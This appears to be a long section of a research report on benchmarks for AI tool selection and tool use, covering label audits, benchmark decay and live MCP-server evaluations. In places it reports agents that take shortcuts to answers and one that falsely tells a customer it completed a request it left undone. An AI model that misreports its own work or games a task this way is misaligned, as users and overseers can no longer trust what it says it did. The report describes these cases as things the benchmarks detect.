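The prompt should be the same for every query. One run should leave out the number of tools to choose, and another should state it, even for single-tool queries.

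#### Separating the cost of combining tools

Single-tool results from the same family show how much of the drop in accuracy on two-tool queries comes only from needing two correct choices. Suppose a model picks the forecast tool in 90% of runs and the booking tool in 80%, with the tool list shuffled for each run. If the two choices are independent, it should pick both in 72% of runs. If it picks both in only 60%, the further drop of 12 percentage points comes from combining the requests.

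The researchers should make this prediction for each family and then average the results. Multiplying the overall averages would give a different answer whenever some families are easier than others:

average of (p₁ × p₂) = (average of p₁) × (average of p₂) + covariance of p₁ and p₂

For example, if a model always finds both tools in one family and finds each tool half the time in another, its predicted rates of finding both tools are 100% and 25%, which average 62.5%. Multiplying the average rates for each tool, 75% and 75%, gives 56.3%. Someone who compared the model's results with the second figure could wrongly conclude that combining requests makes them easier.

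#### Testing distractors separately

Filling the two empty cells in the MetaTool table requires a second factor, the similarity of the tools. Each family should have two lists of the same length, one that includes close alternatives to each of its tools and one with only unrelated tools. With three set sizes, this gives six conditions. If extra tools lower the score by 5 points on the unrelated list and 20 on the similar one, the number of tools matters mainly when the choices are already hard. MetaTool and ToolBench can't be used to detect this interaction because neither varies the two factors independently.

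#### How many queries are needed

For a comparison between two groups of independent queries, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical score and d is the smallest gap the test should detect. With this many queries per group, the test has an 80% chance of finding a real gap of size d at the usual 5% significance level. When scores are around 80%, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 256 queries per group, and a 5-point gap takes about 1,024. Comparing StableToolBench's 61 same-collection tasks with another group of 61 would reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

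Queries from one family share tools and wording, so they aren't independent. Researchers should therefore estimate the margin of error by resampling whole families instead of single queries. Comparing queries within a family may reduce the number of queries needed, because differences between families then affect the comparison less.

#### Adding dependence

Joined requests test only parallel use. Each family can also test sequential use by including a query with the same label in which one call depends on another, such as the request for an outdoor table if Saturday will be dry. Comparing results on this query and the parallel version, with the same two tools and the same list, shows how much difficulty the dependence adds. Scoring the sequential queries requires running the tools, or at least checking the order of the calls and the values passed between them.

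## Checking the labels and keeping the benchmark working

Wrong labels alone can create a gap between single-tool and multi-tool scores. If 5% of a benchmark's single-tool labels and 15% of its multi-tool labels are wrong, a model that always chooses the right tools will score 95% on the single-tool queries and 85% on the multi-tool ones. A research group therefore has to measure the errors in each set before publishing, and repeat some checks later because tools that run on live services keep changing.

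### Six ways an item can be wrong

*Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Amazon, audited the training data of ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, most of which ChatGPT wrote. Each item pairs a request with the sequence of API calls that should answer it. The study applied three criteria to the request and three to the calls.

| Criterion | What it requires | Faulty example |
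|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The request gives every detail the tools need | A user asks about "a famous actor" without naming one |
| Coherence | The parts of the request belong together | A user wants a used car's details from its identification number, and also the trending Google searches |
| Solvability | The available APIs can do what the user asks | A user wants to create a temporary email address, but the APIs only list domains and fetch messages |
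| Parameter alignment | The values in the calls match the request | A user wants a logo for a blog called "The Creative Mind", and the call leaves the name empty |
| Sufficiency | The calls cover everything the user asked for | A user wants a video made from fashion images, and the calls fetch images and then unrelated trending videos |
| Minimality | No call is unnecessary | A user wants basketball news, and the calls fetch basketball news and then finance news |

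The examples for sufficiency and minimality come from the instructions that the researchers gave their checking program. The others come from the datasets.

A request that isn't specific enough can still be useful in a test. If a user doesn't name the actor, a good assistant asks which one, and When2Call rewards that response. The same request is a faulty item in ToolBench because its label is a series of calls, which a model can make only by inventing a name.

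### How far people agreed

The researchers marked 50 items from each training set by hand. They began by all marking the same 20 ToolBench items and measuring their agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of items and chance would give 70%, κ is 0.5. The average κ was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability. Iskander and colleagues call this strong agreement, but 0.41 is low for a question as basic as whether the listed tools can do the job. They discussed their differences and then divided up the remaining items, so most of the items used to test the program have marks from only one person.

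### What the automatic check found

The checking program used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When the researchers asked it directly whether a request was specific, its answers matched the human marks 54% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74% when the model instead had to copy out the value of each required parameter from the request, and the request failed if any value was missing. To check coherence, the model judged whether each sentence could plausibly follow the one before.

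The researchers ran the check on about 125,000 ToolBench items and 4,200 ToolAlpaca items. The last two columns show how often the program agreed with the human marks on the 50 items from each set.

| Criterion | ToolBench items with an error | ToolAlpaca items with an error | Accuracy on ToolBench | Accuracy on ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 20.4% | 17.5% | 74% | 88% |
| Coherence | 22.1% | 4.1% | 82% | 98% |
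| Solvability | 18.2% | 12.7% | 90% | 92% |
| Parameter alignment | 47.9% | 33.1% | 70% | 76% |
| Sufficiency | 33.6% | 13.6% | 78% | 88% |
| Minimality | 45.1% | 15.9% | 76% | 86% |
| At least one error | 84.0% | 44.8% | 86% | 76% |

The 86% in the last row is about what a program would score by calling every item faulty. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that people found an error in 41 to 44 of the 50 ToolBench items, so such a program would have scored between 82% and 88%. The real program caught most of the faulty items but also flagged five of the six to nine sound ones, so it can't be relied on to recognize good items.

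The same arithmetic for ToolAlpaca implies that people found an error in 29 of the 50 items (58%) and that the program flagged 35 (70%). The program flagged only 44.8% of the whole training set. A random sample of 50 would almost never differ from the full set by that much, so the hand-marked items probably weren't typical. The two datasets may therefore be closer in quality than the 84% and 45% figures suggest.

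The program also missed about 40% of the unneeded calls that people found in each set, so the true rates for minimality are probably higher than the table shows.

### Are multi-tool data worse?

ToolBench items need one to five API calls, and ToolAlpaca items need one or two. ToolBench has more errors on every criterion, but this may not mean that multi-tool data are worse.

However, the datasets also differ in their documentation. ToolBench uses real APIs, whose developers often document them badly, while a language model wrote ToolAlpaca's documentation in a uniform style. Iskander and colleagues mention both the number of calls and the documentation as possible causes, but two datasets aren't enough to separate their effects.

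Part of the gap comes from how the researchers count errors. Their guidelines treat a message with only one request as coherent, so a dataset with more of these messages automatically has a lower incoherence rate. Longer sequences also have more chances to go wrong, even when the individual calls are equally reliable. If each call has a 15% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, then 15% of one-call items and 39% of three-call items contain at least one.

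The difference in coherence is the one most likely to reflect how multi-tool queries are made. Qin and colleagues often gave ChatGPT loosely related tools and told it to use them together, which produces requests like the one about the car and the Google searches. ChatGPT produced ToolBench's solutions by trying real services, so some of the unneeded calls may be attempts that led nowhere.

A better test would compare error rates between ToolBench's single-tool and multi-tool instructions, which share a source and documentation style, but the published rates cover each training set as a whole. The comparison would also need to group items by number of calls, because even the single-tool instructions involve several APIs of the same tool.

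### Training on the filtered data

Iskander and colleagues then tested whether removing faulty items helps a model learn. They trained LLaMA-7B on different subsets of ToolBench and Vicuna-7B on different subsets of ToolAlpaca, and measured pass rates.

| Training items | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 35% | 48% |
| Items that met the three criteria for requests | 49% | 52% |
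| Items that met all six criteria | 52% | 54% |
| Full original training set | 45% | 56% |

Each subset had 10,000 of ToolBench's 73,000 items or 2,000 of ToolAlpaca's 4,200. On ToolBench, scores were 17 points higher with the filtered items than with a random sample of the same size, and 7 points higher than with the full set. Each score had a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so the gain over the random sample is clear. On ToolAlpaca, the margin was 10 points because the test had only 100 requests, and the differences are too small to support a conclusion.

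Filtering the requests produced most of the gain on ToolBench. Adding the three criteria for calls raised the score by only 3 points, perhaps because the program is least accurate on parameters.

The test may favor the filtered training data, because both had to be specific, coherent and solvable. Five people checked 674 of the 1,100 queries in ToolBench's test set before it was used. They found that 27.6% lacked details, 21.5% were incoherent and 32.7% were unsolvable. They discarded 37.7% of the 674 and repaired others, leaving 420.

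The repairs kept the number of requests in each query the same, which matters for a multi-tool test. One incoherent query asked for classic films on YouTube, a playlist of film music and the latest versions of three programming languages. In the repaired version, someone learning to program still makes three requests, for videos about C++, an audio copy of a particular video and the latest versions of the same languages.

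A model can suggest corrections to a benchmark's labels. While preparing *Switchcraft* (2026), researchers found wrong function calls and parameters in ConFETTI, a set of 506 function-calling conversations. They gave GPT-5 each conversation, the available functions and the existing label, and it flagged suspected errors and suggested corrections. A person then accepted each suggestion, declined it or edited the item by hand. People never see the errors GPT-5 misses this way, so they should also check a random sample of the items it didn't flag.

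### When a benchmark stops working

Even a correctly labelled benchmark is of little use if nobody else can run it. In *ToLeaP*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun 33 tool-use benchmarks and managed to bring seven into a platform that tests a model with one command. They counted a benchmark as reproduced if at least two models scored within 5% of the published results on all its measures.

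They gave up on MetaTool, among other benchmarks, because they couldn't find its evaluation code or correct answers and its creators didn't reply to their messages. Its data weren't lost, since Lee and colleagues tested new models on it the same year. But their tool count and scoring differed slightly from the original, which shows that groups rebuilding a benchmark separately can end up running different tests.

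Other benchmarks ran but gave misleading scores. SealTools capped answers at 256 tokens (short pieces of text), which cut many of them off. T-Eval had a mistyped formatting marker for Llama 2 models. Chen and colleagues examined over 3,000 failures and attributed at least 10% to wrong information in the benchmarks.

ToolBench's main problem was that the online services had changed. Chen and colleagues could no longer connect to many of the tools, so they tried simulating them with GPT-4o. The original code was also slow, and ToolLLaMA could take more than an hour to process a single query on their computers.

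Xiong and colleagues measured how much of ToolBench's test set still worked in 2025. GPT-4o wrote a call to each of the 3,225 tools, and the researchers ran it. They rejected a tool if the response contained a message such as "404," "unauthorized" or "blocked," but didn't count failures caused by GPT-4o using a wrong parameter or name. This left 1,067 tools (33%) and 212 of the 1,200 queries (18%), since a query was kept only if all its tools worked.

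This kind of decay probably removes multi-tool queries faster than single-tool ones. If each tool had a 33% chance of still working, independently of the others, 11% of two-tool queries and 4% of three-tool queries would survive. The 212 surviving queries involve 551 tools, at least 2.6 per query on average, so the actual survival rate of 18% is much higher than independent failures would produce. Tools must have failed in groups, as they would if a provider closed its whole service. A query that relies on one provider would then be more likely to survive than one that relies on three. Xiong and colleagues don't give separate counts for single-tool and multi-tool queries, so the faster loss of multi-tool queries is an inference.

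Deleting broken queries keeps the test realistic but makes it smaller and may change its mix of queries. Replacing services that no longer work with stored or simulated responses, as StableToolBench does, keeps more queries. Xiong and colleagues decided against this because the quality of the simulated responses could affect the scores.

### Finding flaws in the records of agents' runs

Some flaws are hard to see in the finished dataset but become obvious when an agent tries the task. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 read the task files of 168 benchmarks. In the 23 benchmarks for agents and tool use, it reported major flaws, meaning flaws that make a task unsolvable, in 20.6% of 3,337 tasks. This figure probably includes false alarms. On a different benchmark, an earlier model,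 Opus 4.6, found 14 of 21 flaws that the maintainers had fixed independently. The researchers also checked 11 of its findings on other tasks by hand and judged eight correct and one partly correct.

For that benchmark, the researchers found that the agent caught more flaws when it read records of earlier runs along with the task files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports a similar gain on a set of scientific programming tasks, where adding the records raised the number of known flaws found from 10 to 11 out of 12 (83.3% to 91.7%). That is a gain of only one flaw, and the results on another benchmark were mixed.

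Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, developed this method further. A transcript is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. They wrote prompts that have a language model scan transcripts for four kinds of flaw:

- The agent can see the answer, for example in a file it was not supposed to use.
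- A tool or the software environment fails for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.
- The task doesn't state the required answer format.
- The agent can guess the answer easily.

The model rates each transcript from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether the agent passes). In one flawed task, the agent had to run a research project's code and report the labels on a graph. It instead read the labels in the script that draws the graph. A benchmark with tools has the same flaw if the agent can find or remember an answer without calling the tool, as Claude 3.5 Haiku often did on ToolHop.

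The scanners varied widely in accuracy. With GPT-5.4, the scanner for guessable tasks caught 93% of the cases that people confirmed and wrongly flagged 14% of the other transcripts. For tool failures, which matter most for benchmarks on live services, the GPT-5.4 scanner caught 74% of cases and the Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner caught 17%. About five in six of GPT-5.4's reports of tool failure were false alarms. The people who graded these transcripts could see the scanners' reports, which may have made their grades agree with the reports more often.

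Scanners also misread unfamiliar tasks. In τ²-Bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, and GPT-5.4, used as a scanner, mistook an order number that one gave the other for a leaked answer. Mohl and colleagues recommend that people confirm what the scanners report. A scanner also can't detect a fault in the scoring program if the transcript doesn't show it.

The experts who checked official verdicts for Vaghasiya and colleagues could also find scoring errors. On the Berkeley leaderboard, the scoring program sometimes failed a run because of a difference in punctuation or a part of the final state unrelated to the task.

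When models only have to name tools, there are no tool results to scan. But MetaTool also prompts models to explain each choice. If several strong models pick the same tool, it isn't labelled as correct, and they give a sensible reason, the label needs checking.

### A checklist before and after release

The size of the hand check should come first, because it determines what the group can say about its labels. If people find errors in a share p of n randomly chosen items, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

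m = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For example, 24 wrong labels in a sample of 200 give an error rate of 12%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 4.5 points, so the true rate is probably between 7.5% and 16.5%. The table's time estimates use the 10.8 minutes per task that Vaghasiya and colleagues needed to review full transcripts. Checking a list of tool names should be quicker.

| Items checked | Margin if 10% are wrong | Margin if 50% are wrong | Hours of work |
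|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points | 13.9 points | 9 |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 9.8 points | 18 |
| 200 | 4.2 points | 6.9 points | 36 |
| 400 | 2.9 points | 4.9 points | 72 |

If people find no errors at all, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is misleading. Mohl and colleagues instead calculate how many items people must check to be 95% sure of finding at least one error:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × s)

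Here s is the chance that a reviewer notices an error. If 5% of items are wrong, reviewers need 59 items if they notice every error and about 75 if they notice 80% of errors.

A group that wants to compare single-tool and multi-tool scores can work through the following steps:

1. Check 200 random single-tool queries and 200 random multi-tool queries, and publish a separate error rate for each. Some groups already publish margins. For *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), researchers marked 100 random examples from each of three datasets and gave 95% intervals.
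2. Have two people judge each item separately against the six criteria, and report their agreement before they discuss it.
3. Ask reviewers which other tools on the list would also work. In *APPSELECTBENCH* (2025), a Microsoft benchmark for choosing among 100 desktop applications, reviewers approved 99.8% of the labels they checked. But they judged whether the listed applications could do the job, which wouldn't reveal a missing one. The label for a weather question accepts web browsers, while the label for sending an email accepts only Outlook, though a browser can do that too.
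4. Give people the same queries, tool lists and instructions as the models, and keep every individual answer. With 200 answers per set, the margin is at most 7 points. When most people choose the same unlabelled tool, check the label.
5. Run a program that picks tools only by matching keywords. In the Microsoft benchmark, such a program scored 56.0%, compared with 1.6% for random choice and 63.3% for GPT-5. It beat several smaller models, including Llama 3 8B at 54.2%. Report this score separately for single-tool and multi-tool queries, since wording may give away more in one set than in the other.
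6. Save a dated copy of every tool description and schema, along with real responses to the reference calls. Publish the labels, prompts, scoring code and exact model versions, including the version of any model that acts as judge. Vaghasiya and colleagues also kept the human verdicts separate from the official ones, so that later researchers could see what had changed.
7. Call every live tool again at regular intervals. When tools fail, publish a new numbered version that lists the removed queries by type, and rerun the older models on it. A score from the 1,200-query ToolBench test and a score from the 212 surviving queries can't go in the same ranking.

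## Testing on live tool servers

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built benchmarks on working MCP servers instead of lists of tool descriptions. ToolBench had used real services in 2023, but most of them later stopped working. MCP made a new attempt easier because researchers can install a fixed version of a server in a container, a sealed software environment that behaves the same on any computer, and reset it between tasks. They still can't control the outside services that some of these servers contact.

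### What changes in the construction

Using live servers changes how a benchmark is built. Duplicate tools can stay in the benchmark. For example, MCP-Atlas has three servers for web search and two for weather, and an agent can use any of them because its score depends on its final answer. The tool descriptions come with the servers, including the defects covered earlier. Queries take longer to write because the writer has to run the tools to learn the answer. The label is usually a list of facts or record changes instead of tool names.

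The table compares four of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Size | Who wrote the tasks | How the agent finds tools | How the benchmark scores a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 36 servers, 220 tools, 1,000 tasks | Paid experts | From a list of 6 to 37 tools | A model checks the final answer against a list of facts |
| LiveMCPBench | 70 servers, 527 tools, 95 tasks | Computer science students | By searching the whole collection | A model reads the full record of the run |
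| MCP-Bench | 28 servers, 250 tools, 104 tasks | o4-mini, with human inspection | From the needed servers and ten others | A program checks the calls and o4-mini grades the run |
| ThinkingBox-Bench | Five sets of 27 to 38 tools, 507 tasks | Researchers | From the tools of one business | A program checks the records the agent leaves behind |

### MCP-Atlas

Bandi and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, gave their experts rules for writing tasks. A task had to require outside data, and its answer had to stay the same throughout the evaluation period. The prompt couldn't name a server, a tool or a parameter. The expert also had to supply a reference solution, consisting of a series of tool calls that solves the task, and a final answer based on the results. Writing and checking each of the 1,000 tasks took 4.6 hours on average.

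An expert then ran each task's reference solution on the real servers, and another reviewed whether the task was correct and solvable. A further reviewer checked that the prompt didn't name any tools or servers. A language model compared the answer with the reference solution, and people audited a random sample.

In one task, a user researching advertising asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman, and for the start date and locality of their company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. The agent sees 12 tools and needs three of them. One searches for research papers, and the other two search Notion, where the company keeps its campaign data. The nine distractors include three other Notion tools, several Slack tools and a tool that reads a stored knowledge graph.

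Scale Labs, the Scale AI site that hosts the benchmark's leaderboard, shows two models' answers to this task. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in the knowledge graph, which held data about a construction company, and gave up. GPT-5 searched Notion and found three campaigns tied at 15%.

To score an answer, Bandi and colleagues split the reference answer into separate factual claims, 4.7 per task on average. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reads only the agent's final answer and gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0. Numbers within 5% of the reference count as correct. The agent passes a task if its claim scores average at least 0.75.

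The advertising task has five claims, two about the paper and three about the campaigns. GLM 4.5 got credit for only the two about the paper, so it scored 0.4. An agent that missed one claim would score 0.8 and pass, so this pass rule is more lenient than an exact-set score. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.9, the best model's pass rate fell from 82.2% to 71.2%.

The May 2026 version of the study covers 20 models. Meta's Muse Spark came first with 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 78.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 40.2%. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

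Results also depend on which model judges the answers. Three judges scored every answer, and a tested model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points between judges. Opus 4.7 ranked second when Gemini was the judge and fifth when Claude Opus 4.6 was.

### Searching among hundreds of tools

An agent in MCP-Atlas always has the right tools on its list. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *LiveMCPBench* to test whether an agent can find the right tools itself. They collected 5,588 server configurations from a marketplace and dropped the servers that required an access key, so that anyone could run the rest. After removing low-quality servers by hand, they had 70.

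Three students proposed 300 everyday tasks, such as summarizing the news and saving the summary as a PDF, and solved them with the tools. Three other students checked the tasks and kept 95. Many of the answers change from day to day, so the researchers recorded the key points a successful run has to cover instead of a fixed answer.

At each step, the agent can either call a tool or search for one. A search returns the five tools with the highest score:

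score = (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool)

Here s_server is the similarity between the search text and the server's description, and s_tool is its similarity to the tool's description. A tool with a similarity of 0.5 on a server with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.32, while a tool and server that both have a similarity of 0.6 score 0.22. A well-matched server can therefore make up for a vaguely described tool.

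Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 completed 71% and GPT-5 completed 53%. The other nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, completed between 31% and 48%. Most of them used only one tool per task on average, compared with 2.7 for Sonnet 4. The researchers conclude that combining tools leads to success. Success may also lead to using more tools, since a model that fails at the first step never gets to use a second one.

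People sorted the failures of the two Claude models into four groups. Nearly half were retrieval errors, in which the agent's search was sensible but the retriever didn't return the right tool. For example, when an agent searched for a way to convert a YouTube video to MP3, the retriever missed a downloader whose description mentioned extracting audio tracks. The success rates imply only about 48 failed runs, so roughly two dozen were retrieval errors.

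Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 79% to 64% when each search returned one result instead of five, which supports the idea that retrieval matters. The rate stayed at 79% with ten results, suggesting that the tools the retriever had missed weren't ranked just below the top five.

The judge model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with people on about 80% of these models' runs. In 45% of its errors, the judge accepted the agent's mistaken conclusion that it had finished the task. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Qwen2.5-72B lowered GPT-4.1's success rate from 39% to 27%, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

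### One server or several

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used o4-mini to generate the tasks in *MCP-Bench*. The model looked for chains of tools in which one tool's output can serve as another's input, and wrote a task for each chain. It then rated the tasks, discarded any that scored below 9 out of 10 for solvability or below 5 for usefulness, and rewrote the rest as vaguer requests that leave out the tool names and steps. People inspected the results.

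The finished set has 56 tasks that need one server, 30 that need two and 18 that need three. Each task also comes with ten unneeded servers, which add over 100 tools to the list.

A program checks whether the tools the agent calls exist, whether the inputs fit the schema and whether the calls run. Then o4-mini grades the agent's tool choices, planning and results five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers average the grades. Because o4-mini also writes the tasks, the grades may favor agents that solve a task the way o4-mini would.

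Each of the 20 models formatted at least 85% of its calls correctly, and most exceeded 95%. Overall scores ranged from 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.75 for GPT-5. Wang and colleagues conclude that strong models now differ from weak ones in planning rather than in making valid calls.

Their separate results for one server and for several help compare the difficulty of the two settings. The table shows two of the grades, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

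| Model | Suitable tools, one server | Suitable tools, several servers | Task fulfilled, one server | Task fulfilled, several servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.781 | 0.749 | 0.658 | 0.701 |
| o3 | 0.751 | 0.691 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.716 | 0.657 | 0.542 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.741 | 0.625 | 0.544 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.638 | 0.517 | 0.358 | 0.339 |

All 20 models got lower grades for choosing suitable tools with several servers than with one, by 0.085 on average, so choosing tools seems to be harder across servers. The grade for fulfilling the task hardly changed, and it rose for 13 of the 20. The models possibly completed about as much of the work because they could recover from a poor choice by trying another tool, which a static test doesn't allow.

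The two groups contain different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. One-server tasks in MCP-Bench usually need several tools, so this isn't a comparison of single-tool and multi-tool queries.

### Checking what the agent did

A judge that reads only the final answer can't tell whether the agent did what it says it did. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and tells the guest it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty.

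*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces ThinkingBox, which checks for such cases by comparing the business's records after the run with the required result. In the hotel task, the booking must contain the request and the support ticket must be marked as solved. The agent can make its calls in any order, but it fails if it changes anything else. In 30 of the 507 tasks, a model also checks the reply, for instance to confirm that the agent told the guest the room isn't guaranteed.

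The tasks cover online retail, travel, car insurance and two internal help desks. The agent must follow a written policy of roughly 900 to 3,700 words. A second model plays the customer and gives details such as the booking number only when the agent asks. The servers run live, but their records are invented, so every attempt starts from the same state.

Each model attempts each task 20 times. For a task that a model completes with probability p on each independent attempt, the chances of succeeding at least once and of succeeding every time in k attempts are:

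at least once: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

every time: pᵏ

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts overall. It completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts and succeeded in about 36% of attempts on the rest. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row, so its results vary more between tasks than between attempts.

GPT-5.4 did nearly as well on average, at 65.4%, but completed only 25.3% of the tasks every time, compared with 91.1% at least once. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, completed only 10.9% every time and 89.4% at least once. A benchmark that runs each task once, as MCP-Atlas does, can't measure these differences.

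### Scores of current models

The table shows the newest published scores. The MCP-Atlas scores come from the Scale Labs leaderboard in late 2026. The ThinkingBox scores come from the paper's autumn 2026 results and are averaged over 20 attempts.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | ThinkingBox |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 66.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 82.3% | 57.4% |
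| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 58.3% |
| o3-pro | 44.5% | 19.3% |

Scale Labs' MCP-Atlas leaderboard had no entry for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, though Scale Labs ranks both on some of its other benchmarks. The papers on LiveMCPBench and MCP-Bench cover only models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models perform.

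The two benchmarks rank some models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on MCP-Atlas and 33 points behind it on ThinkingBox. Most of the ThinkingBox deficit comes from car insurance, where Opus 4.6 scores 8.3%, and travel, where it scores 21.1%. It scores 68.6% on retail. A model's skill at finding and combining facts, which MCP-Atlas mostly tests, doesn't seem to predict how well it changes records under a company's rules.

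### How often the wrong tool is the cause

MCP-Atlas has the most detailed evidence on why agents fail. For each failed run, Bandi and colleagues gave a language model the agent's record, the reference solution and the claims the agent missed, and the model chose the main cause from a list of 11. The table shows the share of failures assigned to each cause for all 20 models together and for two of the strongest.

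| Main cause of the failure | All models | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before finishing | 18.7% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Combined the results wrongly | 12.0% | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Called no tool | 10.5% | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| Didn't recover from a tool's error | 10.3% | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| **Chose the wrong tool** | **9.0%** | **1.7%** | **11.2%** |
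| Misread a tool's output | 7.6% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Gave a tool the wrong inputs | 6.9% | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Stated a fact that no tool returned | 4.1% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Made an error of logic | 4.1% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Ignored a condition in the request | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Choosing the wrong tool was the main cause of 9.0% of failures. The models failed about 35% of their runs, so wrong-tool failures occurred in about 3% of all runs. The rate was about 4 per 1,000 tasks for Opus 4.7 and about 57 per 1,000 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

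This category covers only cases where the model picked a tool that couldn't do the job although a suitable one was available. MetaTool would also count two other causes as selection errors. A model that calls no tool has made the wrong first decision, and a model that stops early has often left out a tool it needed. Adding both gives 38%, an upper limit because some models that stopped early may have needed only another call to the same tool. Confusing one tool with another is thus a minor cause of failure on MCP-Atlas, but failing to use every needed tool may be a major one.

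In MTU-Bench's multi-tool conversations, by contrast, most errors came from choosing the wrong tool. The models tested were older, and scoring against fixed labels could also mark a reasonable alternative as wrong.

The failure shares for individual models need caution. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 stopped early in under 4% of their failures and chose the wrong tool in 4% or less. Every other model stopped early in at least 11% and chose the wrong tool in at least 6.6%. Bandi and colleagues take the drop in early stopping for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as a sign that newer models keep going until the end. But all three models differ from the rest in the same way despite coming from different companies, so a change in how the diagnosing model worked could also explain the pattern.

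The share of failures that come from tool selection also depends on whether the agent has to search for its tools. On MCP-Atlas, the agent gets a list of 15 tools on average that always includes the right ones, and few failures come from choosing the wrong tool. On LiveMCPBench, nearly half of failures come from a search that doesn't return the right tool. The retriever causes most of these failures, and a better model can reduce them only by searching again in different words.

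ThinkingBox's failure categories are less informative about tool selection. Li and colleagues attribute 79.9% of failures to "tool usage," but this category covers any run in which the agent didn't recover from an error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup. Either a wrong choice of tool or a wrong booking number could lead to any of these.

### What live servers give up

All MCP-Atlas tasks need at least two tools, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how much harder multi-tool tasks are than single-tool tasks. It also doesn't hold constant the length of the tool list, the number of tools needed or the difficulty of the question. Bandi and colleagues leave tests that vary the distractor tools to future work.

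**Repeatability.** In April 2026, Scale Labs changed the MCP-Atlas judge, let agents retry after temporary tool errors and replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate is 62.3% in an older part of the leaderboard page and 69.8% in the current ranking. This 7.5-point difference is larger than the gap between many models ranked next to each other.

Live services also change on their own. Bandi and colleagues warn that some tasks may become impossible or trivially easy over time. *LiveMCPBench* lists network timeouts among the causes of failed runs, so an outage can lower a model's score.

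Several groups have therefore moved back toward controlled servers. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) has 178 tasks on 141 locally run servers, because remote ones made results hard to reproduce. *MCPMark* (2025) starts each of its 127 tasks from a fixed state and checks the result with a script. According to its documentation, ThinkingBox on OpenEnv, a platform that packages such test environments, reports infrastructure failures separately from failed tasks.

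Fixed records don't make scores fully stable, however. Microsoft reported 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 on ThinkingBox, while the paper gives 32.1%.

Testing one model on MCP-Atlas takes 2 to 18 hours on one workstation, about 4,700 judge calls, and accounts with some of the outside services. Testing a model on ThinkingBox takes 10,140 conversations. MetaTool's two-tool test needs only one reply to each of 497 queries, and a short program can score most of the replies.

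In the advertising task, the user asks for "the date of our campaign with the biggest engagement rate," which suggests one campaign. But three campaigns tie, and the claims require the dates and localities of all three, as well as a statement that they tied. If an agent describes the paper correctly but reports only one campaign, it could get half marks for the date and the locality and nothing for the tie. It would then score 0.6 and fail, although it answered the question as asked. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that some claims depend on how a reader interprets the prompt.

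### When a static set is the better instrument

A static set is more useful for testing a single step, such as whether a new description makes a tool easier to choose. For that test, a developer needs to change only the description and keep the queries and other tools the same. On a live server, the agent might choose the wrong tool and then recover, or choose the right one and then fail for another reason, so the pass rate would hide the description's effect.

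A static set also suits a comparison between single-tool and multi-tool queries. Detecting a 5-point gap with live tasks requires roughly 1,000 of each kind, and at 4.6 hours per task, writing them would take over 9,000 hours of expert work. A group can generate static queries much faster and spend most of its time checking labels.

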